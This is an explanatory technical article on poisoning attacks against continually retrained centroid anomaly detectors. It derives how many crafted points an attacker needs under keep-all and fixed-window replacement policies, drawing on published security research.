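# Keeping or Replacing Training Data in Continually Retrained Anomaly Detectors

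## How a retrained detector learns from the data it accepts

An anomaly detector builds a model of normal data from a collection of ordinary examples and flags anything that departs too far from that model. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) points out that this approach suits problems in which examples of trouble are scarce or new kinds of trouble may appear. The main case is computer security, where conventional defences search for signatures, the known byte patterns of past attacks, and so miss attacks that nobody has catalogued yet. An anomaly detector can catch a new attack if the attack looks unlike normal traffic.

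Normal data can change legitimately over time, which is called drift. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) gives two examples: network traffic varies with the time of day, and the calls that programs make to an operating system depend on which programs are running. The signals monitored in industrial plants also drift, so operators often retrain detectors on data from the running plant, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Without retraining, a detector would raise more and more false alarms as drift accumulated. Some operators retrain in batches and others, at the extreme, after every new data point.

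The new training data come from live operation, and hardly anyone inspects them. Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 requests to the web servers of a single research institute over ten days, or about one every six seconds. Labeling them all by hand would largely defeat the purpose of having a detector, so in practice the detector's own output determines which data it learns from next. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that continuous learning lets a detector follow changing conditions but also lets an adversary shape the change, perhaps too gradually for anyone to notice.

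### The centroid detector

Most of the exact results on this problem concern one very simple method. A centroid detector takes the mean (the centroid) of its training points and calls a new point normal if it lies within a fixed distance of that mean. With training points x₁, …, xₙ the centroid is

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and the detector flags a point x as anomalous when ‖x − c‖ > r, where ‖x − c‖ is the distance between the two and r is the radius. In two dimensions the normal region is a disc, in three a ball, and in higher dimensions a sphere of the same kind.

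To turn a web request into a point in such a space, Kloft and Laskov count how often each run of three consecutive bytes occurs in it and scale the resulting list of counts to a standard length. There are 256³ possible runs, so the space has about 16.8 million dimensions, but any one request has non-zero values in only a few hundred of them. Requests with similar byte patterns end up close together.

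The radius r does not change when the detector retrains. It is the alarm threshold, which an operator usually sets and then adjusts by hand after looking at false alarms. In several of their experiments, Kloft and Laskov chose r to give a false positive rate of 0.001, meaning that the detector flags one normal request in a thousand. At the institute's volume of traffic, that is about 15 false alarms a day. They also fixed the radius for security, because an attacker could try to inflate it if the detector relearned it from incoming data.

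Barreno and colleagues chose this detector in 2006 because they could analyze it exactly, and they wrote that it was not meant to represent the state of the art. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the first analysis of the attack to work by Blaine Nelson in 2005 and by Nelson and Anthony Joseph in 2006. The method can be made more flexible with a kernel, which replaces ordinary distance with another measure of similarity, so that the sphere corresponds to a curved, irregular boundary around the original data. Kloft and Laskov list several intrusion detection systems that use centroid methods. However, a result proved for the sphere does not automatically hold for other detectors.

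### One update, step by step

Only points that the current detector classifies as normal enter the training set. Suppose the data are single numbers, the training set is 8, 9, 11 and 12, and the radius is 3. The centroid is 10, so the detector accepts anything from 7 to 13.

A reading of 15 is 5 away from the centroid, so the detector flags it and does not add it to the training set. The next reading is 13, exactly at the edge of the accepted range. The detector accepts it and adds it to the set, which now holds five points with a mean of 53/5 = 10.6. The radius is still 3, so the detector now accepts anything from 7.6 to 13.6.

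In general, when a set of m points gains a point x and loses none, the centroid moves from c to

c + (x − c) / (m + 1).

Adding the new point moves the centroid towards it by a fraction of the distance between them. In the example, the distance is 3 and the fraction is one fifth, so the centroid moves 3/5 = 0.6. The calculation takes the same small amount of work however many points the set already holds.

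The admission rule keeps out extreme values, so it blocks sudden legitimate changes as well as sudden attacks. If a new application produced readings around 15, this detector would keep flagging them until something moved the centroid or an operator intervened. The rule accepts gradual changes, and the update formula doesn't distinguish honest users from attackers, so the reading of 13 had the same effect on the centroid whichever of them produced it.

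### What the attacker can do

The theory considers an attacker who wants the detector to accept one point that it currently flags, such as a web request that exploits a flaw in a server. This point is called the target, A. The attacker cannot alter or delete stored training data but can send new data to the system like anyone else. Kloft and Laskov compare this to having permission to append to a file but not to overwrite it. The detector starts from clean data. In the simplest version of the theory, the attacker also supplies every new point. This worst-case assumption helps the attacker considerably, because legitimate points would otherwise pull the centroid back.

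The analysis also assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current position of the centroid. This is reasonable because security engineers do not normally rely on keeping an algorithm secret, and an attacker who can eavesdrop on the protected application sees roughly the same normal traffic that trained the detector. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defends the general practice of erring towards an attacker who is too strong. A guarantee that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one who knows less.

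Such attacks are called poisoning. In the NIST glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning attacks as those in which an adversary "interferes with a model during its training stage", and they use the term data poisoning only when the adversary controls part of the training data. For a detector that retrains on what it accepts, poisoning means adding crafted points to the training data so that the retrained detector errs in the attacker's favour. Barreno and colleagues (2010) give the example of a spammer who plans to advertise watches and first sends a harmless message containing the same words in a different order. A filter based only on single words learns from the harmless message to let the advertisement through.

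### The best single point

Where should the attacker place a point in order to move the centroid as far as possible towards the target in one update? Kloft and Laskov give a short proof. Write a for the direction from the centroid to the target, as an arrow of length one, and write the attacker's point as x = c + b, so that b is its offset from the centroid. The admission rule requires b to be no longer than r. By the update formula the centroid moves by b/(m + 1), and the part of that movement which lies in the direction of the target is

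(b · a) / (m + 1) = ‖b‖ cos θ / (m + 1),

where θ is the angle between the attacker's offset and the direction of the target. The attacker controls two things, the length of b and the angle. The largest permitted length is r, the largest possible cosine is 1, and both are available at once by choosing b = r·a. The best point is therefore

x = c + r·a,

which lies on the boundary of the sphere, exactly where the line from the centroid to the target crosses it.

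Any other choice gives a smaller push. A boundary point 60 degrees off the line gives half the push, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. A point on the line but only halfway out to the boundary also gives half. A point beyond the boundary gives none, because the detector rejects it.

After the update the centroid is still on the same line, so the same reasoning applies to each later point. The whole attack therefore takes place along one line, however many dimensions the data have, and the example with single numbers leaves out nothing essential. Suppose the target in that example is 14.5 and the detector keeps all its data. The attacker sends 13, which moves the centroid to 10.6 and the boundary to 13.6. The attacker then sends 13.6, a value that the original detector would have flagged, and the centroid moves to 11.1 and the boundary to 14.1. A third point at 14.1 moves the centroid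 to about 11.53, and the detector now accepts values up to about 14.53, which includes the target.

The lower edge has also moved, to 8.53, so the detector now flags a reading of 8, which was part of its original clean training set. This side effect is relevant to a disagreement about how to classify the attack. Kloft and Laskov describe it as an attack on integrity, which lets something harmful through, while Vassilev and colleagues list the poisoning of centroid detectors among attacks on availability, which degrade a model's overall performance. Moving the sphere far enough does both. But the attacker aims to get one point accepted, which fits NIST's own definition of targeted poisoning (a changed prediction on a small number of chosen samples) better than its availability category.

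With real data, the ideal point may not exist, because not every list of three-byte counts corresponds to an actual string of bytes. Finding the closest string is computationally hard. Kloft and Laskov got near enough in their experiments by joining pieces of ordinary requests, but the resulting requests were longer and more conspicuous. Their theory doesn't account for this difficulty, so it overestimates the attacker, which is safer for a defender than underestimating.

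### Measuring the attacker's progress

Kloft and Laskov measure an attack by its relative displacement, D: how far the centroid has moved towards the target, in radii. If the centroid began at c₀ and stands at cᵢ after i attack points, then

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r.

In the example, the centroid moved from 10 to 11.53 and the radius was 3, so D is about 0.51. Dividing by the radius makes D comparable across detectors of different sizes. Sideways movement does not count toward D.

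The attack succeeds once the target lies within one radius of the moved centroid. The centroid does not have to reach the target; only the edge of the sphere does. The displacement needed is therefore the target's distance beyond the boundary:

D needed = ‖A − c₀‖ / r − 1.

The target of 14.5 lies 4.5 from the original centroid, or 1.5 radii, and the attacker needs a displacement of 0.5.

Forgetting to subtract that one radius leads to large errors, because real attacks can lie just outside the sphere. Kloft and Laskov measured how far 20 published exploits against web software lay beyond the boundary of a centroid detector trained on 1,000 normal requests. The nearest, an overflow attack on WebAdmin, was 0.058 radii outside, and the farthest, an attack on Microsoft's IIS web server, was 0.179 radii outside. Their distances from the centre were 1.058 and 1.179 radii. Using those distances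 as the displacement needed would overstate it by a factor of about 18 for the nearest exploit and between six and seven for the farthest.

Two passages in the paper could lead readers to make this mistake, because they compare the attacker's reach with the target's distance from the original centre. The paper's simulations use the correct quantity, the displacement needed, which they put at 0.18 for the IIS exploit. The distinction affects every estimate of how many attack points are needed, since that number grows exponentially with D if the detector keeps all its data and, for most replacement rules, in proportion to D if the training set has a fixed size.

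### What happens to the old points

So far every admitted point has stayed in the training set for good. The alternative is a fixed window, in which the set remains at n points and each admitted point displaces another. If x_old is the point that leaves, the centroid moves from c to

c + (x − x_old) / n.

A replacement policy is the rule that says which point leaves, if any. Kloft and Laskov consider keep-all and four policies for a fixed window:

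- Keep-all never removes a point, and the detector needs to store only the current centroid and the number of points behind it.
- Oldest-out removes the point that arrived earliest, so the detector must store all n points and their order of arrival.
- Random-out removes a point picked by chance, which again requires all n points in storage.
- Average-out removes a copy of the current mean in place of any real point, and the detector stores nothing but the centroid.
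- Nearest-out removes the stored point most similar to the new one, and the detector must keep all n points to find it.

Average-out, the least intuitive of these rules, replaces x_old with c, so the formula becomes c + (x − c)/n. This looks like the keep-all update, except that the divisor stays fixed. Each update multiplies the weight of all earlier data by 1 − 1/n, so old data fade gradually and no individual point ever leaves the set.

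The policies already differ after a single update. Suppose the detector holds the original set of 8, 9, 11 and 12, with 8 the oldest point, and admits 13. Keep-all moves the centroid from 10 to 10.6, and average-out moves it to 10.75. Oldest-out discards the 8 and moves it to 11.25, while nearest-out discards the 12 and moves it only to 10.25. Random-out moves it to between 10.25 and 11.25, depending on which point it discards, and its four possible results average 10.75, the same as average-out. The large move under oldest-out is partly luck, because the oldest point happened to be on the opposite side of the centroid from the attacker's point. If the 12 had been the oldest, oldest-out would have moved the centroid only to 10.25, the same as nearest-out.

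The proof about the best single point still holds under oldest-out, random-out and average-out, because the attacker's choice of x does not affect what leaves the set. The best point to send is still the boundary point on the line to the target. Under nearest-out, x also determines which stored point is removed, so an attacker who wants the largest move has to account for both effects.

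## Keeping every training point

When a detector keeps every training point, the number of attack points needed to move the centroid grows exponentially with the distance moved. Nelson first worked this out in his 2005 master's thesis and presented it with Joseph in 2006.

The question came out of practical work on email viruses. In his doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) recalls that he and his colleagues had built a detector for infected messages leaving a network and had never considered that someone might contaminate its training data. The detector used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a more flexible boundary around normal data than a sphere. Nelson analyzed the simpler sphere first and hoped to extend the result later, but in 2010 he reported that this had still not been done.

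### The logarithmic bound

Suppose the detector starts with n clean points and retrains after every new one, and the attacker supplies all the new ones. When the i-th attack point arrives, the set holds n + i − 1 points, and the new point makes it n + i. The best attack point lies one radius from the current centroid, so it moves the centroid by 1/(n + i) radii. After i attack points the relative displacement is

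D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i).

A comparison with the curve 1/x turns this sum into a simple formula. The curve falls as x grows, so 1/(n + 1) is smaller than the area under it between n and n + 1, 1/(n + 2) is smaller than the next strip of area, and so on. The whole sum is therefore smaller than the area between n and n + i, which is ln(n + i) − ln(n). This gives

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n),

and, turned round to give the number of attack points,

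i ≥ n(e^D − 1),

where e is about 2.718. Barreno and colleagues stated this second formula in 2006, citing Nelson's thesis. Kloft and Laskov later gave an alternative proof, which treats the sum as the difference between two harmonic sums (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on). Anyone checking that proof will find that the update rule as printed makes the first step 1/n, although the sum that follows starts correctly at 1/(n + 1).

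In the example with the readings 8, 9, 11 and 12, three attack points moved the centroid by 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7, or about 0.51 radii, and the bound is ln(7/4), or about 0.56. The attacker needed a displacement of 0.5 radii to reach the target. The second formula gives 2.6 points for that displacement, so the attacker needed at least three. The bound is almost exact for larger sets. If a detector starts with 1,000 points and the attacker needs a displacement of one radius, the formula gives 1,718.3 points, and the exact sum passes one radius at the 1,720th attack point.

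The bound covers every possible sequence of attack points. An attacker can't do better by accepting a poor position now in exchange for a larger push later, because the i-th step divides by n + i wherever the earlier points lie. Kloft and Laskov note that the attack that is best at each step is therefore also best over the whole sequence.

### Why each push is weaker than the last

Each attack point added to the training set reduces the effect of the next, because the centroid is the average of all the points kept. If the set starts with 1,000 clean points, the first attack point moves the centroid by 1/1,001 of a radius. The thousandth moves it by only 1/2,000 of a radius, since the set by then also contains 999 earlier attack points. Together, the 1,000 attack points move the centroid about 0.69 radii.

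The training set must grow by a factor of e for each further radius of displacement. A set of 1,000 points must grow to about 2,718 for a displacement of one radius, 7,389 for two and 20,086 for three. The attacker must therefore add about 1,718 points for the first radius, another 4,671 for the second and another 12,697 for the third.

Nelson showed that the problem is equivalent to stacking blocks so that they overhang the edge of a table as far as possible. In the best stack, the outer edge of each block lies directly under the centre of mass of everything above it. If the blocks are two radii long, the centre of each newly added block is one radius from the old centre of mass, just as each attack point is one radius from the old centroid. The clean data correspond to a weight on the outer edge of the top block. A tall enough stack can overhang by any distance, but the number of blocks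 needed rises very quickly with the overhang.

Keep-all also does not make any target permanently safe, because the sum 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … grows without limit, though slowly. The number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the displacement, but it can still be within reach when the displacement is small and the data arrive fast. The web servers that Kloft and Laskov recorded received about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker who supplied the entire stream at that rate could move a detector that started with 1,000 points by three radii in about 32 hours.

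### Limiting the number of retrainings

Many detectors retrain in batches, which limits the attacker in a second way. Barreno and colleagues analyzed an attacker who can insert M points over T retrainings. In their main model, the sphere has a starting position but no clean training data, so only the attacker's points count towards the mean.

Between retrainings the sphere stays where it is, so all the attack points in a batch should go to the same place, the boundary point nearest the target. If a batch takes the training set from P points to Q points, the centroid moves by (Q − P)/Q, or 1 − P/Q radii. The first batch moves it by exactly one radius however many points it contains, because there is nothing else in the average. Write M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on for the size of the set after each retraining. Adding the movements gives

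D = T − (M₁/M₂ + M₂/M₃ + …),

with T − 1 ratios in the bracket. The attacker wants their sum to be as small as possible. When the ratios are multiplied together, everything cancels except the first size and the last, so if the first batch is a single point the product is always 1/M. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, which means that the set should grow by the same factor at every retraining. The result is

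D ≤ T − (T − 1) · M^(−1/(T − 1)),

or, for the number of points,

M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T − 1).

For a displacement of three radii, this comes to 27 points with four retrainings, 16 with five and about 9.6 with ten. As T increases further, the number approaches e², or about 7.4. With four retrainings, the attacker sends batches of 1, 2, 6 and 18 points, so each batch after the first triples the set. The first batch moves the centroid one radius and the other three move it two thirds of a radius each, for a total of three radii. With five retrainings, the batches are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points.

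The figures for larger T are slightly too favourable to the attacker, because the formula allows fractions of a point. Barreno and colleagues note that an attacker with no time limit should send one point per retraining. The displacement in radii is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which first passes three at the eleventh point, so no schedule can reach three radii with fewer than 11 points.

Sending all 27 points in the first batch is a poor attack because it moves the centroid by one radius, the same as a single point would. Sending 24 points first and then one in each of the other three batches moves it only about 1.12 radii in total, because the first 24 points stay in the average and reduce the effect of each later point. Holding nearly all the points until the end wastes many of them, because the final batch can never move the centroid by a full radius. Increasing the total number of attack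 points by a constant factor with each batch balances these two effects.

For the same reason, an attacker needs more points when the detector is retrained less often. Every point in a batch has to fit inside the old sphere, so the attacker can't place later points to exploit the movement that earlier ones will cause. No retraining can move the centroid by more than one radius, and three retrainings can't move it three radii, however many points the attacker adds. Barreno and colleagues describe the number of points needed as falling exponentially as the number of retrainings increases, but in this example most of the fall comes early. Going from four retrainings to five saves the attacker 11 points, while going from ten to twenty saves just over one.

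### Batches with clean data at the start

A real detector normally starts with some clean data, and Nelson's dissertation gives the corresponding formula. With n clean points, T retrainings and D measured in radii, the attacker needs

M ≥ n(1 − D/T)^(−T) − n,

which is never less than n(e^D − 1). The argument is the same, except that the clean data now weigh against the first batch too. As Kloft and Laskov point out, limiting the number of updates does not remove the exponential growth. It can only add to the attacker's cost.

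The table applies Nelson's formula to a detector that starts with 1,000 clean points. Its two smallest displacements are those Kloft and Laskov measured for the nearest and farthest of their 20 web exploits.

| Displacement needed (radii) | 1 retraining | 5 retrainings | 10 retrainings | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 62 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.179 | 218 | 200 | 198 | 196 |
| 1 | impossible | 2,052 | 1,868 | 1,718 |
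| 3 | impossible | 96,656 | 34,401 | 19,086 |

Rare retraining is a strong defence against distant targets but a weak one against near ones. Retraining in one large batch instead of after every request would increase the number of points an attacker needs for the farthest exploit by only about 11 percent, or 22 points. But the attacker would also have to wait for the retraining, and that delay may help the operator more than the extra points.

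An operator who records batch sizes would also have a good chance of noticing an attack that uses a few large batches to reach a distant target. To cover three radii in five retrainings, the attacker must make the training set grow to two and a half times its size at each retraining, and the final batch alone contains more than 58,000 points.

### How much clean data stands behind the centroid

The number of attack points needed is proportional to n, the number of clean starting points, so a smaller clean set weakens the guarantee proportionally. For the farthest exploit, at 0.179 radii, the attacker has to add about 19.6 percent to the existing data. This is about 19,600 points for a set of 100,000, about 196 for a set of 1,000 and three for a set of ten, where two would fall slightly short. If there are no clean data, as in the main model of Barreno and colleagues, the first attack point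 moves the centroid a full radius and the detector then accepts any of the 20 exploits. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged this weakness for targets near the boundary and gave the formula with n clean points as the remedy.

For a detector already in operation, n is the number of points in the training set when the attack begins, including the legitimate data accepted since installation. Under keep-all, the detector therefore becomes harder to move the longer it runs undisturbed. An attacker who takes over the whole stream at its usual rate needs about a fifth as long as the detector took to collect its data, which is two days after ten days of operation, or ten weeks after a year. If an operator rebuilds the detector from a small sample, it loses this protection and has to build it up again.

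The formula also assumes that the starting data are clean. The admission rule can't protect the first training set, because no detector exists yet. A working detector would reject a point 20 radii from the centroid, but ten such points among the first 1,000 would shift the centroid by 0.2 radii, more than any of the 20 exploits required. Scaling each point to a standard length, as Kloft and Laskov did with their web requests, limits how far out a point can lie, but it doesn't establish that the data are clean. An operator who relies on the keep-all bound should therefore inspect the initial set much more carefully than later data.

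### The radius and the distance to the target

The derivation needs a fixed radius r, because each push is r/(n + i), which shrinks steadily only if r is constant. The logarithmic bound would no longer apply if an attacker could inflate the radius during the attack.

A smaller fixed radius makes the attack much harder, because the target is then more radii away. Barreno and colleagues observed that a tightly fitted sphere is more robust for this reason. With a target 12 units from the centroid, a starting set of 1,000 points and a radius of 4, the attacker must move the centroid two radii, which takes about 6,389 points. The same attack takes 19,086 points with a radius of 3 and 147,413 with a radius of 2.

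Even for targets just outside the boundary, a small change in the radius can matter more than the retraining schedule. If an operator reduced the radius by a tenth, the number of points needed for the farthest exploit would rise from 196 to about 363, and the number for the nearest from 60 to about 190. The detector would also raise more false alarms, because it would flag every normal request in the outer tenth of the old radius. The number of such requests depends on the data.

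The exponential growth matters only when the target is far away, measured in radii. For small displacements the logarithm is almost a straight line, and Kloft and Laskov remark that the keep-all bound was nearly linear over the range they observed in experiments with real exploits. At 0.179 radii the attacker needs 0.196n points. If every push had the full strength of 1/n, as it does under average-out, the attacker would need 0.179n, so keep-all raises the number of points by less than 10 percent. At three radii it multiplies the number by more than six. None of the 20 exploits was close to three radii away, and the protection against attacks like these comes mostly from the size of n.

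### The objection to keep-all

Kloft and Laskov call the logarithmic result optimistic and "unfortunately not quite useful". They object that a detector retrains to follow changes in normal data, and that remembering every point largely defeats this purpose. Nelson had reached much the same view of his own result by 2010. He wrote that the detector adapts less well to ordinary changes as data accumulate, which makes it considerably less useful. He also called its retraining policy unrealistic, along with the assumption that the attacker controls all the data once the attack has begun.

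The limit on the attacker also limits legitimate change, because the derivation uses only the position of each new point and the number of points already in the set. If normal behaviour shifts by one radius, a keep-all detector with n points needs at least 1.718n new ones to follow it fully, even if every new point lies at the best possible place on the boundary. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues described the general trade-off, in which relying more on prior information makes a detector harder for an adversary to manipulate but also reduces the influence of legitimate new data.

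## Fixed-size training sets

An operator who wants a detector to keep following change can fix the training set at n points, so that a new point has as much influence after a year as on the first day. This is also true of an attacker's points. Kloft and Laskov proved that an attacker who supplies all the data needs a number of points proportional to the distance they want to move the detector, whereas the number grows exponentially with distance for a detector that keeps all its data. They concluded that a detector with a fixed-size training set "cannot be considered secure".

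### Average-out: every push has the same strength

The average-out update moves the centroid by (x − c)/n, and the best attack point lies exactly one radius from c, so each attack point moves the centroid 1/n radii. The number of earlier attack points does not appear in this expression. After i attack points the displacement is therefore

D = i/n,

and the attacker needs nD points, rounded up to a whole number. In the example with the readings 8, 9, 11 and 12 and a radius of 3, the centroid moves from 10 to 10.75 and then to 11.5. The boundary reaches the target of 14.5 after two attack points, where the keep-all detector held out until the third.

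This result is a theorem and is exact for a window of any size. It also limits every other attack, because no admitted point can move the centroid more than 1/n radii towards the target.

Kloft and Laskov call the result "surprisingly pessimistic", since the update rule differs from keep-all only in its divisor. But with a fixed divisor, the attacker's earlier points lose influence along with the clean data, so they do not make the detector harder to shift later.

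Statisticians call this kind of average an exponentially weighted moving average. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024) defines it by a forgetting factor β, which multiplies the weight of every earlier point at each step, and gives the half-life of the data as −log 2/log β. For average-out, β is 1 − 1/n, so with n = 1,000 the earlier data lose half their weight in about 693 updates. After 1,000 attack points, the clean data still carry about 37 percent of the weight, but the centroid has moved a full radius because the weighted average of the attacker's points is about 1.58 radii from the centroid's initial position.

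*Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) describes the same change of divisor in a detector for data streams. The detector's basic update gives the t-th point a weight of 1/t. Replacing 1/t with a constant makes the detector gradually forget older points, and each update still takes a fixed amount of time and memory.

### Random-out: the same result on average

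Random-out removes a real point, and the attacker cannot know which one. Each of the n stored points is equally likely to be removed, so the average position of the removed point is the centroid, c. The expected move is therefore (x − c)/n, as under average-out, and the expected displacement after i attack points is again i/n. Kloft and Laskov (2010) present both results together in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*. In a longer version from the same year, they state the random-out result as a separate theorem and specify that the expectation is over the choice of removed points.

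The theorem describes an average, but individual attacks don't vary widely around it when the window is reasonably large. The following estimate is a new calculation from the update rule, not one of Kloft and Laskov's results. Each random removal adds an error to the centroid's movement, equal to the removed point's distance from the centroid divided by n. These errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If all the clean points start within one radius of the centroid, the variance of the stored points along the line of attack starts at no more than one squared radius. Attack points placed exactly one radius ahead of the centroid move this variance towards one squared radius and, on average, never above it. The standard deviation of D after i attack points is therefore at most √i/n.

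With n = 1,000 and 1,000 attack points, the limit is about 0.03 radii around an expected displacement of one radius, so a defender who removes points at random has almost no chance of being saved by luck. With a window of ten points and ten attack points, the limit is 0.32 radii, and the displacement can vary noticeably from one attack to another.

### Oldest-out: faster than average-out

Kloft and Laskov treat oldest-out more briefly. In 2012 they wrote that it can "be handled similarly to the average-out rule", because under both rules the attacker knows in advance what will leave the set. Their longer 2010 version adds that the pessimistic result for average-out still holds. The textbook by Joseph and colleagues has headings for attacks on average-out, random-out and nearest-out, but none for oldest-out.

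An attacker who knows which point will be removed can work out where to put the next one, but how far the centroid moves also depends on where the removed point lies. Average-out removes a copy of the current centroid, which has moved with the attack. Oldest-out removes a point collected before the attack began, and the centroid gets further from that point as the attack proceeds. Kloft and Laskov dismiss constant factors in the update rule as negligible, which is reasonable for deciding whether growth is linear or exponential, but a factor of two matters to an operator because it halves the number of points the attacker needs.

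The calculation that follows is also new, and it applies their update rule to oldest-out one step at a time. Suppose the clean points arrived in random order, so that the point about to leave lies, on average, at the original centroid. When the displacement is D, the attacker's next point lies D + 1 radii from the original centroid. Replacing a point at zero with one at D + 1 moves the centroid by (D + 1)/n, and the new displacement is

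D + (D + 1)/n.

If we add one to the displacement before and after the update, we can see that each update multiplies D + 1 by 1 + 1/n. The displacement therefore grows like compound interest:

D = (1 + 1/n)^i − 1 ≈ e^(i/n) − 1, for i up to n.

The displacement D is about 0.65 after half a window of attack points and about 1.72 after a full window. Under average-out, it is 0.5 after half a window and 1 after a full window.

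Solving the formula for the number of attack points gives i ≈ n ln(1 + D) for a displacement of D, while the keep-all bound gives n(e^D − 1). Apart from the factor n, the two expressions are inverse functions. Average-out requires a number of attack points between the two.

The compound growth stops when the last clean point leaves the training set. Each later update removes one of the attacker's own points, the earliest of which lies one radius ahead of the original centroid. The centroid's speed drops abruptly from about 2.72 radii per n points to about 1.72, then settles close to 2.

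The long-run speed follows from a short argument. The attacker placed each of the n points in the window one radius ahead of the centroid as it stood at the time. Those positions date from 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n updates ago, or (n + 1)/2 updates ago on average. The present centroid is the mean of the n points, so once the movement is steady it lies one radius ahead of where it was (n + 1)/2 updates ago. It therefore covers

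2n/(n + 1) radii per n points.

For n = 1,000 this is 1.998 radii, about twice the speed under average-out, because the window's mean trails its newest point by only about half a window. Under average-out, some very old data always keep a little weight, so the mean age of the data is n updates and the centroid moves one radius in n updates.

The attacker cannot improve on this by placing some points less far forward. The centroid is an average of stored points, and each attack point can lie at most one radius beyond an earlier centroid, so placing a point further back never moves a later centroid further forward.

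The expression with the power of 1 + 1/n is the exact expected displacement when the clean points are in random order. The version with e is an approximation for large n, and the speed of 2n/(n + 1) is a long-run limit. The actual order can change the outcome, especially in a small set. In the example, two attack points are enough for the detector to accept 14.5 if 8 and 9 are the oldest readings, but the attacker needs three if 12 and 11 are the oldest. Real data seldom arrive in random order, and an attacker could begin when the points about to be removed lie on the far side of the centroid from the target.

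### What the attack costs under each policy

The table gives the approximate number of attack points needed against a detector that holds 1,000 points when the attack begins. The numbers are calculated, not measured.

| Displacement needed (radii) | Keep-all | Average-out | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 1,670 |

The average-out figures are exact, and random-out has the same figures on average. The keep-all figures and the first two oldest-out figures come from the large-n formulas, which differ from the exact counts by less than one percent. The last oldest-out figure lies beyond the first window, so it comes from applying the update rule through the second window.

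The choice of policy makes little difference when the target is just outside the boundary. A displacement of 0.18 radii, roughly what the farthest of the measured web exploits required, takes only 19 percent more points under keep-all than under oldest-out. A displacement of three radii takes more than 11 times as many under keep-all as under oldest-out. An attacker who supplied all of the institute's requests would need between 16 and 20 minutes to reach the near target under any of the policies. The distant target would take about 2.75 hours under oldest-out, about five hours under average-out, and 32 hours under keep-all.

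The first push moves the centroid about 1/n radii under every policy, so the policies start out almost the same and separate only as the centroid moves. At a displacement of D radii, the attacker's speed in radii per n points is about e^(−D) under keep-all, 1 under average-out, and 1 + D under oldest-out while clean points are still leaving. These speeds are 0.84, 1 and 1.18 at 0.18 radii, and 0.37, 1 and 2 at one radius.

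The comparison assumes that all the detectors hold the same number of points when the attack begins. A keep-all detector that started with 1,000 points and ran undisturbed for ten days at the institute's rate would hold about 146,000. An attacker would then need about 28,800 points to move it 0.18 radii, but still only 166 or 180 to move a detector with a fixed window of 1,000 the same distance.

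### Keep-all on a logarithmic clock

Keep-all and average-out both move the centroid a fraction of the way towards the new point. Under average-out the fraction is always 1/n, and under keep-all it is 1/(n + i) for the i-th new point. One can treat the running total of these fractions as the reading of a clock. For average-out the reading after i points is i/n. For keep-all it is approximately

s = ln(1 + i/n).

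Substituting s for i/n in the average-out result D = i/n gives D = s = ln(1 + i/n), which is the keep-all bound. A keep-all detector therefore follows the same course as an average-out detector, but increasingly slowly as data accumulate. By the time the training set has doubled, s grows at half its original rate. In the table, i/n reaches 0.18 after 180 points under average-out, while s takes 197 points to reach the same value under keep-all.

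The substitution also works for streams other than the best attack. Suppose the average new point depends only on the centroid's current position, as it would if honest users and an attacker contributed in fixed proportions. Both detectors then follow nearly the same average path when n is large. The attacker can still reach every position under keep-all that it could reach under average-out, but it has to send more points to get there.

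An operator can also let the training set grow and then fix its size. For example, a detector might keep every point until it holds 100,000 and then switch to average-out with n = 100,000. At the switch, a new point has practically the same influence under either policy. Afterwards, an attacker who supplies all the data needs 100,000 points for each radius of displacement. Under continued keep-all, the attacker would have needed about 171,800 points for the first radius and more for each one after that. In exchange for this weaker protection, the detector stops becoming less responsive to legitimate change.

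This clock cannot be used for oldest-out, because the centroid's next move depends on both its current position and which point is about to be removed.

### What a larger window buys and costs

In all the fixed-window formulas, the number of attack points needed is exactly or very nearly proportional to the window size n, whether the target is near or far. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend a large n as a compromise between a small window and keep-all.

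When the attacker's target is near, a modest increase in n protects the detector more than a change of policy does. At 0.18 radii, the attacker needs about 199 points against an oldest-out window of 1,200 points, slightly more than against a keep-all detector that held 1,000 when the attack began. When the target is distant, a fixed-size training set must be much larger to match keep-all. At three radii, the attacker needs 19,086 points against the keep-all detector, and matching that would take an n of about 6,400 with average-out or about 11,400 with oldest-out.

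A larger window also gives a steadier model of normal data, because random variation in a few points affects it less. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) notes that a shorter moving-average window follows the data more closely but raises the standard error of the estimated spread, which is proportional to 1/√(n − 1) for a window of n points. Cutting a large window to a quarter of its size roughly doubles that error.

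The main disadvantage of a larger training set is delay. If legitimate behaviour shifts, a window twice as long needs twice as many new points to adapt. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) describes the trade-off between noise and lag as classical and traces it to work on adaptive filters by Widrow and colleagues. Under oldest-out and random-out, storage also grows with n. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* lists memory among the drawbacks of a sliding window, along with possible sudden changes in the detector's predictions and the difficulty of choosing a size.

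Policies with the same n can reflect different amounts of history, which complicates comparisons between them. When the incoming points are independent and normal behaviour is stable, the centroid of an average-out detector varies as much as the mean of 2n − 1 points. An oldest-out window of 2n − 1 points also has the same mean age as average-out, n updates, so both centroids move at the same long-run speed under attack. Average-out with n = 1,000 is therefore more fairly compared with an oldest-out window of 1,999 points.

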